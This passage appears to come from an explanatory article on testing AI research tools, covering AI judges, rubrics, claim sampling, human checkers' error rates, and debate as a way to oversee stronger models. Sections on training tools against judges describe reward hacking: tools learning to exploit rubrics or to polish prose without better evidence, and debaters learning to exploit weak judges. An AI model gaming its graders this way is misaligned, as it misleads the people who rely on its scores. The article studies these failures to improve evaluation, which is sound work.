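This is an achievement, but it is weaker evidence than meeting Epoch's standard would be. One answer will win the comparison even if both miss the same important trial. Experts may also favour an answer because it covers more, and AI answers are often longer. In the breast cancer study, the models typically listed several observations where an expert had given one or two. An expert asked to write an exhaustive answer might have won more often.

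People also differ in what they prefer. In most of the datasets in Omar and colleagues' study of preferences between AI outputs, alpha among the human judges was below 0.2. Many of these datasets involved images, speech or video, where taste matters more. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts comparing pairs of chatbot conversations agreed 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. A preference study should therefore report how often its judges agreed, since a 60% win rate means little if another panel might have reversed it.

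Experts' preferences are a sensible measure of whether an answer is clear and useful. They reflect accuracy better if the experts have to check the main claims and list the errors in both answers before choosing.

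## Can another AI model do the grading?

Experts who check every claim before grading an answer give the most trustworthy grades, but they are slow. Doctors in a study by Jung and colleagues took about six minutes to compare each fact from an AI answer with Cochrane reviews. GPT-5.1's clean-room answers to the 268 questions contain roughly 13,400 facts, so one doctor would need about 1,340 hours to label one tool's answers. Most developers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluating a whole report this way costs $0.50 to $1.

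### Claims, rubrics and comparisons

In its narrowest use, the judge checks whether a claim's cited source supports it. Most citation audits work like this. Han and colleagues extend the check to sentences without a citation by finding the earlier sentences they depend on and using those sentences' citations. When their judge read the full sources and checked 20 claims at a time, it had an F1 of 0.92 and cost $3.46 per thousand claims. Showing it only excerpts cut the cost to $0.95 and the F1 to 0.87.

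A rubric is a list of requirements that the judge checks one by one. One task in *LiveResearchBench*, a test by Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), is to find the size of the American market for enterprise AI services. An item in its rubric reads "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?" The judge gives 1 point if the report has both figures and 0 otherwise, even if the report has one of them or explains how to find them.

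Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, use weights from −5 to +5 and allow half marks. Negative weights are for mistakes, so "satisfied" then means that the report made the mistake. Here are four invented items for the blood-pressure question:

| Item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whether the drug works in people over 65 | +5 | Satisfied (1) | 5 |
| Says that the main trial covered only ages 40 to 60 | +4 | Partially satisfied (0.5) | 2 |
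| Mentions side effects | +2 | Not satisfied (0) | 0 |
| Counts a review of the trial as separate evidence | −3 | Satisfied (1) | −3 |

The score is the total points divided by the sum of the positive weights, or 4/11 = 0.36. An answer that met the second and third items in full and avoided the mistake would score 6/11 = 0.55, even if it left out whether the drug works. Sharma and colleagues call items with a weight of 4 or 5 mandatory, but their formula doesn't fail a report for missing one. They point out that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish, so reporting the mandatory items separately is worthwhile.

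The third use is to compare two reports. To measure depth of analysis, Wang and colleagues have the judge score both reports on five qualities, such as whether they weigh alternatives. A report wins if its total is more than one point higher. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) ask tools to write the related-work section of a recent paper, and the judge compares the result with the paper's own version.

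Wang and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking the judge for one overall mark, and its marks agreed with people's less than 60% of the time. Once the judge had rated a report well overall, it rarely checked closely enough to find the errors.

### Four benchmarks and their judges

| Benchmark | What it measures | Who wrote the criteria | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
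| DEER, Han and colleagues | Reports on 50 expert-level topics, using the same 101 items for each | Experts, who also wrote guidance for each topic | 84% on which of two reports is better (two experts: 79%) |
| ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues | Answers to 101 varied questions, using 2,593 items specific to the questions | People with a strong science or technology background | Macro F1 of 0.72–0.76, or 0.53–0.57 with half marks |
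| LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues | Presentation, consistency, coverage, depth and citations, on 100 questions | GPT-5 drafted the coverage items and experts corrected them | 82% to 100%, depending on the measure |
| DeepScholar-Bench, Patel and colleagues | Organisation, essential facts, and the choice and use of sources, for 63 papers | The papers' authors, whose own text is the standard | 66% to 83%, depending on the measure |

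Readers can't use the last column to rank the judges, because the four teams measured agreement differently. LiveResearchBench has the highest figures and the most generous method. For presentation and coverage, a person first answered each yes-or-no item alone, then read the judges' answers and reasons and chose the judge they preferred. The 98.3% for presentation is how often the person chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or both. But those two judges gave opposite answers to about 16% of the items, so one of them had to match the person's own answer on each of those.

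For consistency and missing citations, the people reviewed only the problems the judges had flagged. They confirmed 82% and 86% of these, respectively, but those figures don't measure how many problems the judges missed. A judge that flagged one obvious contradiction per report and missed ten others would score 100%.

The judge's weakest result in DeepScholar-Bench was on deciding which of the authors' references were important. It matched the majority of the annotators, who were computer science PhD students, 65.9% of the time. That is a kappa of only about 0.32, and the judge recognised only about half of the references the students considered important. Patel and colleagues call the alignment strong, which is hard to accept for this measure. The 71.4% agreement on organisation may also rest on very little data. All the percentages in that comparison are multiples of one-seventh, as they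 would be if people had judged seven pairs of reports. Five matches out of seven would be compatible with a true rate from 29% to 96%.

ResearchRubrics reports a more informative check, with nine annotators and 303 reports. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, dropped to 0.53–0.57 when half marks were allowed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that half marks add ambiguity. They may be right, but part of the drop comes simply from having a third label, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three.

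### Matching people isn't the same as being right

SciConBench has one of the more careful validations of an AI judge. Two doctors labelled 129 facts from AI answers, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. Jung and colleagues then tried three models as judges, with various prompts and settings, and chose GPT-5.4 mini.

On factual precision, the judge agreed with the two doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.526 with one doctor and 0.497 with the other, an average of 0.512, compared with 0.519 between the doctors. On factual recall, the judge agreed with the doctors slightly better (0.695) than they agreed with each other (0.658). It also passed the alternative annotator test on both tasks. Its macro F1 against the final precision labels was 0.837, which suggests that some of its disagreements with a single doctor were that doctor's mistakes.

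Two limitations weaken this result slightly. The team chose the best of many set-ups on the same facts they used to report its performance, which tends to overstate how well it does. Only 19 of the 129 facts contradicted the review, so the validation is weakest for the most serious kind of error.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) seems to show an AI judge doing better than people. The researchers had GPT-5.5 choose the better of two research reports that an automated system had written after running experiments. They also recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, with five people judging each of 10 pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%), while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

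The experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, which is low, since choosing at random would produce 50%. This low agreement also makes the judge's 68% less surprising. Suppose 70% of experts prefer one report in each pair and 30% prefer the other. Two experts will then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, as in the study. A judge that always picked the more popular report would agree with individual experts 70% of the time. So 68% is about what one would expect from a judge that usually sides with the majority, as this one did on 8 of the 10 pairs. We can't tell from the study whether the majority preferred the better report.

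Even when human graders are fairly accurate, an AI judge can agree with them as often as they agree with each other and still give the wrong overall score. Suppose half of a tool's claims are supported. Two doctors each mislabel 15% of the claims, at random and in both directions. They agree with each other 74.5% of the time, and each marks about 50% of the claims as supported, because their mistakes cancel out over many claims. An AI judge also mislabels 15% of the claims, but always by accepting unsupported ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', it too agrees with each doctor 74.5% of the time, yet it marks 65% of the claims as supported because every mistake raises the score.

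### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the total. Let *p* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. Then:

reported share = *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose that half the claims are supported, and that the judge accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. It will report 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

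*p* = (reported share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.625 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.5

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The judge's mistakes also make the differences between tools look smaller. If another tool had 80% of its claims supported, the same judge would report 82%, and the true gap of 30 points would look like 19.5 points.

To find *a* and *b*, people have to label a sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must come from the same kind of material the judge will grade, because its error rates depend on the material. An unsupported claim is easy to reject if the cited page is on another subject, but much harder if the page describes the right drug in the wrong age group. Suppose the tester measures *b* as 30% on news articles, then uses the judge on clinical trials, where it accepts 50% of unsupported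 claims. If half the claims are supported, the judge will accept 72.5% of all claims and the corrected figure will be 65%, still 15 points too high. The same problem can arise with a new tool whose mistakes are subtler than the old one's.

The sample also has to be large enough. If *b* is estimated at 30% from 100 unsupported claims, the true rate could easily be between 21% and 39%. The corrected share could then be anywhere from 42% to 56%, even if *a* is known exactly. Labelling only the claims the judge rejected, as in LiveResearchBench's check of flagged problems, isn't enough to calculate either rate.

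The correction fixes the total but not the individual verdicts. In the example, 24% of the claims that the judge accepted are unsupported, and the formula doesn't identify which ones. The correction also can't fix the people's errors. If they and the judge accept the same unsupported claims, the estimate of *b* will be too low.

### Length, order and familiar prose

Long reports tend to score higher on rubrics. In ResearchRubrics, Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and scored 0.677, while Perplexity's averaged about 1,800 and scored 0.566. Among reports from the same tool, length correlated moderately with score, at 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI. The higher scores could be fair, because a longer report has room to satisfy more items. Sharma and colleagues say that separating fair credit from bias would take an experiment that varies a report's length while keeping its information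 the same.

Some scoring rules favour short reports instead. Wang and colleagues deduct points based on the number of contradictions the judge finds, regardless of length. At one contradiction per 750 words, a 1,500-word report would score 90 for consistency and a 7,500-word report would score 50. SciConBench limits the advantage of both long and short reports by combining precision and recall into an F1 score. Longer answers generally had higher recall but lower precision, so extra length alone didn't improve F1.

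Judges that compare two reports may also favour whichever comes first or second. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Wang and colleagues average the two sets of marks, and Artiles and colleagues also had their judge compare the research reports in both orders. The tester can then see how often the order changes the verdict, which helps show how far to trust close results.

The evidence is less clear on whether a judge prefers its own writing. The models in Epoch AI's tests overrated their own work, but the benchmark results are more mixed. LiveResearchBench uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and the three systems with the highest average scores all run on GPT-5. Those systems may be the best, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last out of 17 despite being a judge. A judge that is too generous to its own company's reports should agree with people less often on those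 reports. In ResearchRubrics, Google's judge instead agreed with people best on Google's reports (0.760, compared with 0.724 and 0.721 on the others), and OpenAI's judge did about equally well on all three tools.

The choice of judge can still affect a ranking. *Autorubric* (2026) had two judges apply the same 931 rubric items to three research tools. The gap between Google's tool and OpenAI's was statistically significant in Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades (p = 0.003) but not in Gemini 3 Flash's (p = 0.219). A tester with only one judge might therefore have reached a different conclusion about which tool was better depending on which judge they used, though this doesn't prove that either judge was biased.

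### Mistakes that judge and tool share

As with a panel of experts, averaging several judges' verdicts can't correct a mistake they all make. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons of depth, a human expert disagreed with three unanimous judges in 2 of 40 cases. That is a low rate, but a tester who examined only the cases where the judges disagreed with each other would miss both.

Models from different companies may still share habits. Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to propose 300 research ideas each by combining three concepts from a list of 273. About 5% of the distinct combinations that the two models produced appeared on both lists, even though more than three million combinations were possible. These were choices rather than errors, but two models that tend to choose the same ideas may also rate the same wrong answer as plausible.

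The tool and the judge can also make the same mistake because they read the same damaged text. If the conversion software has misplaced a column heading, both will misread the table, even if the judge comes from another company. The judge needs something the tool didn't have, such as the original PDF or an expert's answer. SciConBench's judge compares answers with the Cochrane review, so it doesn't need to work out what the trials showed.

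### Errors only a specialist would notice

A judge may apply a clear rubric correctly and still miss an error because it doesn't know the subject. Han and colleagues tested a remedy on 45 reports, each of which two specialists had also rated. Five models served as judges, first with a general instruction to assess quality, then with more and more help:

| What the judges received | Correlation with experts | Agreement on which report is better |
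|---|---|---|
| General instruction | 0.64 | 66% |
| List of dimensions to consider | 0.67 | 80% |
| All 101 rubric items | 0.62 | 78% |
| Rubric items and expert guidance on the topic | 0.75 | 84% |
| Two experts compared | 0.81 | 79% |

The detailed rubric worked no better than the short list of dimensions. Grading improved when the judge had guidance from a specialist listing what an adequate report on that topic must contain. For the legal question about appealing against a federal agency, the specialist might note that the deadline is 60 days, so the judge could reject a confident, well-cited answer of 30 days.

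An expert has to write guidance for each question, so this approach suits a fixed benchmark better than everyday use. The guidance also covers only what the expert thought to write down. The results may make AI grading look somewhat better than it is, because Han and colleagues built the test without topics that were too difficult for AI to evaluate.

Adding detail to rubric items seems to work less well when a model writes it. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their items with definitions and examples, the judge's agreement with people fell by about 20 points, whereas short examples written by people raised it by one to three points. They suggest that the model may have distorted the items. But its instructions also told it to add missing information, so the judge was probably applying stricter requirements than the people had used. The annotators were not necessarily specialists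 in each topic, so high agreement with them wouldn't show that a judge can catch the errors a specialist would.

### Tools trained to please the judge

Developers also use rubrics to train research tools, as the title of *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) indicates. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores highly. If the judge wrongly accepts some kinds of unsupported claim, training can teach the tool to make more of them. If that happens, the judge's *b* rises, and a correction based on the tool's earlier answers will no longer work.

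A tool can exploit a rubric even when the judge applies it correctly. One of LiveResearchBench's presentation items requires every figure and table to be complete, but a report with no figures or tables passes automatically, so a tool could learn to leave them out. The coverage items are harder to exploit because the judge must not give credit for a placeholder or for a description of how to find the answer.

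A developer who trained a tool on an overall score could also raise that score by improving the prose without improving the evidence. DEER's overall score gives equal weight to seven dimensions, including format and ethics, on which nearly every system does well. GPT-5 with no web access scored 5.88 out of 10 overall, and WebThinker, an open-source research agent that searches the web, scored 5.91. On the integrity of their information, GPT-5 scored 2.11 and WebThinker scored 6.21.

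The four benchmarks can't measure how much this happens in practice, because they test tools only after training. A developer can measure it by keeping some rubric items out of training and having people label a fresh sample of claims afterwards. If the tool improves on the training items but not on the others, or if its score from the judge rises but its score from people doesn't, it has learned to raise its score without doing better research.

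## How can a person check an answer, even one beyond their own knowledge?

A person checking one report has to decide whether to act on its conclusion, which doesn't require knowing the tool's average accuracy. Usually only a few of the report's claims could change that decision.

### A procedure for one report

Suppose a tool has written a report on the blood-pressure drug that contains 142 claims, the average for GPT-5's deep research mode in the DeepTRACE audit. A reader could check it in six steps:

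1. List the claims that the conclusion rests on, by asking of each one whether the conclusion would survive if it were false. Say there are 12, including the ages of the people in the main trial and the size of the effect.
2. Check all 12.
3. Number the other 130 claims, have a random number generator pick 30, and check those too.
4. For every claim in steps 2 and 3, open the cited document, find the passage, and read enough around it to see which people, dose and outcome it describes.
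5. Search separately for evidence that the report left out or that contradicts it.
6. Put the same question to the tool again in a new session, and compare the conclusions and the sources.

The claims in step 3 have to be chosen at random. Otherwise, readers tend to pick claims that look odd or are quick to check, and the error rate among those is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. An odd claim is still worth looking into, but it shouldn't count as part of the sample.

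Step 4 matters partly because the tool may never have opened the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured what share of the links in several systems' reports the systems had opened. OpenAI's Sol opened 16% to 30% of them, depending on the set of questions, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 opened 0.2% to 2.3%. The systems cited mostly from search results, which may include the right passage but often lack the text around it.

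### What a clean sample rules out

If a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the chance that 30 randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

If more than 9.5% of the claims were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. Finding no errors in 30 claims therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 10%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

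| Claims checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be | Time at 6 minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 hour |
| 30 | 10% | 3 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 6 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 30 hours |

The limits are slightly lower when the sample is a large part of the report. If a sample of 30 from a pool of 130 claims contains no errors, the upper limit is 10 wrong claims in the pool, or about 8%. If the reader finds one error in the 30, the formula, which assumes an unlimited pool, gives an upper limit of about 15% instead of about 10%.

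A sample can be used to estimate the error rate, but it can easily miss a particular mistake. If only one of the 130 claims is wrong, the sample has a 23% chance of including it, so the reader should check all 12 key claims, whether or not they are in the sample.

The figure of 6 minutes per claim comes from the doctors who labelled facts for Jung and colleagues. At that pace, checking the 42 claims would take a little over four hours, and checking the whole report would take about 14. The estimate may be low because the doctors compared each fact with one Cochrane review and didn't have to search for evidence.

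In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check 944 claims from research reports against the wider literature, which took more than 400 hours. The first of four rounds took about two-thirds of that time, or roughly 17 minutes per claim. At that rate, the 42 claims would take about 12 hours. Looking up a participant count in a linked trial report is much quicker than checking a claim this way.

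### Checkers miss errors too

The sampling arithmetic holds only if the reader recognises every wrong claim. Huang and colleagues tested whether specialists do this by hiding 143 claims with known answers among those the specialists were checking. The researchers had altered 120 of these to contain the kind of error research tools make, such as a dropped qualifier or a reversed cause and effect. The specialists worked on reports in their own fields and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

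The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84%, so they were much too willing to accept what they read. Their overall score implies that they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly.

If a reader notices only 53% of errors and finds none in a sample of 30, the true error rate could still be about 18%. If the reader notices 73%, it could be about 13%. The planted errors may have been harder to spot than typical ones, but a reader without specialist training would probably do worse on the same claims.

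*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors did even worse. The doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and a similar share of the planted omissions.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor correcting a note often remembers the consultation, which may explain some of the difference, whereas the reader of a research report has usually not seen the evidence before.

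### What the report left out

No sample of the report's claims, however large, can reveal a missing study such as the trial in people over 75.

Omissions are hard for software to catch as well. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms, so the reviewers may also have flagged many things that were fine. Running several AI reviewers is still a cheap way to find more possible errors for a person to check.

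Readers should base their own search on the question rather than the report's wording, because the same search terms tend to return the same studies. For the drug, they could look for a recent systematic review, check a trial register for studies in older people, and search for the drug's name with phrases such as "no significant difference". Before searching, it helps to write down what evidence would change the conclusion.

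The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many studies both missed. Suppose the report cites 12 relevant studies and the reader finds 10, of which 8 are in the report. The reader's search found 8 of the report's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the relevant studies, there are about 15. The two searches found 14 between them, so about one is still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

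The estimate is too low if both searches favour the same easy-to-find studies, as they usually will. Running the same tool again as the second search would lower it further.

Repeating the question is therefore a weak test for omissions, but it can show that an answer is unstable, as some of Elicit's were. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Google was inconsistent 33% of the time about whether it showed an AI Overview for a repeated query. That figure doesn't measure whether the answers agreed.

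If the second run reaches a different conclusion, the evidence or the tool's handling of it is less settled than the first report suggested. Agreement between the runs is much less informative, because the same model may repeat the same mistake.

### How people check in practice

Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, think aloud as they explored the literature with AI tools. Eight of them repeatedly checked author names, publication years and citations by hand. Ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks, such as getting a general overview. They often judged a paper by whether they knew its authors, and otherwise looked at its methods, citation counts, topic or venue.

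These habits are reasonable, but checking names and years won't reveal whether a real paper supports the claim. One participant did say that a citation was real but unrelated to her topic. People who know that researchers are watching may also check more than usual.

Most users check few citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how far they trusted the answers. They checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Even that may overstate how much they checked, because moving the mouse over a citation was enough to show its address.

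The data are from March 2024, but a newer study found similar habits. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system in the study. Even so, satisfaction was high throughout.

Citations raise trust even when nobody opens them. Ding and colleagues gave some participants answers with links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted these answers less than answers with relevant links, but one relevant link raised trust about as much as five.

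Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults and found no such caution. Adding links to an AI answer raised trust by the same amount whether the links were valid or invented. The effect was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six subjects, which included vaccines and climate change. The links did encourage some checking, since people clicked more and spent longer on the answer, but this didn't make them trust the invented links any less.

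A tool's design can get people to click on sources more often without necessarily making them check those sources better. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) had 372 people write essays with an AI assistant that displayed its sources in different ways. When people had to click to see a source's content, they clicked more but put about the same number of citations into their essays.

Peer reviewers can't be relied on to catch bad references either. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 of them, and 23 admitted that they don't thoroughly check references. The sample is small, but people are more likely to overstate their diligence than to understate it.

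### When the tool knows more than the checker

A reader with no medical training can confirm that a trial enrolled people aged 40 to 60, but will find it much harder to judge whether the result also applies to someone aged 75. If they ask an AI model for help, they need a way to tell when its answer is wrong.

Researchers study this problem by choosing questions that are too hard for the person but not for an expert. A non-expert answers with a model's help, and the researchers use experts' answers only to score the result. This is called *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, trace the idea to Cotra (2021) and describe question-answering experiments by Bowman and colleagues (2022) in this tradition. If the non-expert gets close to the experts' answers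 with the model's help, the same way of using the model may also work on questions that no available expert can settle.

The simplest way to help people check an answer is to show them the model's most likely answers, but this helps most when the model is right, which is when people need help least. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, sometimes after seeing its two most likely answers. Seeing them raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right, and by 5 points on the 76 it had got wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

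In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people relied too much on an AI fact-checking assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. People relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A reader can apply this by asking a model for the relevant passages and forming a view before asking for its verdict.

Specialists seem better able to use a verdict. After their first attempt, the specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three increasingly strong AI checkers, and their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. A published breakdown shows how this happened, and its total matches the score after the first AI checker:

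| First judgements | Hidden claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists usually accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones. No group looked at its claims again without the AI, so some of the gain may have come just from the second look. The zero in the last row results from the procedure, which normally reopens a claim only when the AI and the specialist disagree.

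### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The judge wouldn't need to find the flaw in an argument, because the opponent would have a reason to point it out.

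Many early experiments used reading comprehension questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The debaters could quote from it, and the judge had to choose an answer from the argument alone. The usual comparison was *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for a single answer, right or wrong.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than consultancy in this setting. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger advisers made consultancy worse because judges agreed with them more often, even when the advisers were arguing for the wrong answer. In debates, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

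Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

The difference suggests that much of debate's early success came from showing the judge passages from the hidden text. A quotation can show whether a trial included anyone over 60, but not whether the drug would work at 75, because that depends on biology and on other trials. Someone checking a research report can usually open the sources, so they gain less from quotations and need more help working out what the evidence implies.

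*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on people's beliefs about the world, recruiting participants with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains in both groups. When a single adviser argued against what they already believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. The drop was largest among people with mainstream views, from 65.5% to 52.6%.

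*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific subjects, such as mirror life. People chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading either a debate or a single adviser's advice. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while the single adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

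The improvement from 41% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks, because tossing a coin would score 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and for a group that size, a final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate of about 47% to 68%. Changing answers at random would also have moved the score from 41% towards 50%. The experiment is fair evidence that debate can shift people away from false beliefs, but weak evidence that it makes them reliable judges.

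Combining several people's votes worked better. The share of group decisions that were correct rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after the debate, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Talking it over afterwards added nothing, so a reader who wants a second opinion is probably better off asking colleagues separately. Confident judgements were also somewhat more likely to be correct. Across two of the conditions, 75% of the judgements made after the debate with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% of all judgements made after the debate.

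When AI judges were given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for mixed results like these. In their version of debate, one model answers a coding or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. Debate improved the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no difference in two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less for itself once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but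 the same conditions plausibly apply to human judges.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first objection, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A reader could therefore skip the debate and ask a second model for the strongest objections to the report, with a source for each. The reader would also need to open those sources, because critics sometimes invent problems.

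### When the help fails

In most debate experiments, one of the two debaters defends the right answer, but with a research question it's possible that neither does. If nobody knows whether a drug works, a debate between "the drug works" and "the drug doesn't work" will favor whichever side sounds more certain. Both debaters may also rely on the same incomplete search, so neither can mention a trial it missed, such as one in people over 75. Giving the critic its own search makes this less likely.

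The more skilled debater may also win with the weaker case. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds to Stuhlmüller and Byun's worry about systems rewarded for looking good, arguing that the remaining errors may not resemble the human errors reviewers are used to looking for. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the low detection rates among specialists and doctors make it hard to dismiss.

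A non-expert can do much of the checking before asking for help. They can open the main trial, see that it enrolled nobody over 60, and find the small trial that the report left out. A specialist who would need hours to check the whole report might then need only a few minutes to decide whether the missing age group matters.

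## When has a tool been tested well enough to use?

Checking a report by hand takes hours, so people who use a tool regularly would rather rely on a validation, an existing test of its performance. A validation measures how well one version of a tool did one task in one field, with people doing a certain share of the work. If any of these changes, the measured accuracy may no longer apply.

### What a validation covers

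Many tools contain several AI systems, which may differ greatly in accuracy. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, used the review platform Nested Knowledge to repeat a review of the economic burden of pancreatic cancer. The platform's AI found 82% to 87% of the relevant abstracts. It extracted 73% of data items correctly on average, but only 66% of those about costs. The platform had no function for screening full papers at the time, so the team improvised one from the extraction feature. It found 17 of the 61 relevant papers. Someone who read only that the platform was good at "screening" could have wrongly assumed that it was good at screening full papers.

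Results also differ between fields. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, single models extracted about 82% of data correctly from clinical studies and 72% from social science studies, and did much worse on texts that weren't in English.

A tool can change after it has been tested. The extraction feature that Wang-Silvanto and colleagues tested has since become two new ones, and Elicit added table extraction after Bianchi and colleagues had finished testing the tool. A company can replace the model behind a web-based tool without telling anyone. Users can check whether updates have affected accuracy by keeping a set of papers with known answers and running them through the tool again before each project. The set needs to be fairly large, because with 50 items a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% adds only two or three errors, which could easily be chance.

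Rewriting a prompt also changes the tool. RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), the main guidance on using AI in reviews, treats writing prompts as building an AI tool. The effect of a rewrite is hard to predict. In the study by Oami and colleagues, alternative prompts changed accuracy on background data by at most about three percentage points, whereas Mahmoudi and colleagues gained 29 points by rewriting theirs.

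How a team uses the tool also matters. Gartlehner and colleagues got good results with AI-assisted extraction that included a human check, so those results don't apply to a team that skips the check.

Figures from a tool's maker need particular care. Elicit's maker had reported accuracy 13% to 26% higher than that of trained staff, and Bianchi and colleagues ran their test because they could find no full independent report. Nested Knowledge advertises 90% to 100% accuracy for its current extraction feature, citing in-house data and an outside evaluation by the company Certara. That is well above the 73% in the pancreatic cancer review. Both figures may be correct, since the feature, papers and prompts all differed. But a maker can get a high number in many ways that look harmless, such as testing on papers that convert cleanly or publishing only the better of two studies.

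### What RAISE asks for

Under RAISE, a set of papers on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis, developers shouldn't market a tool for this work unless they can show a robust evaluation. They should publish their evaluations, including disappointing results, in enough detail for others to repeat them. They should also state the tool's limitations, declare their funding and keep monitoring performance. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that more than 30 people from evidence synthesis organisations wrote RAISE. It began as a single paper in September 2024, became a set of three in 2025 and was updated in 2026.

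RAISE asks users to look into five things before adopting a tool:

1. its purpose, and whether this matches their task
2. the data its developers used to build and test it
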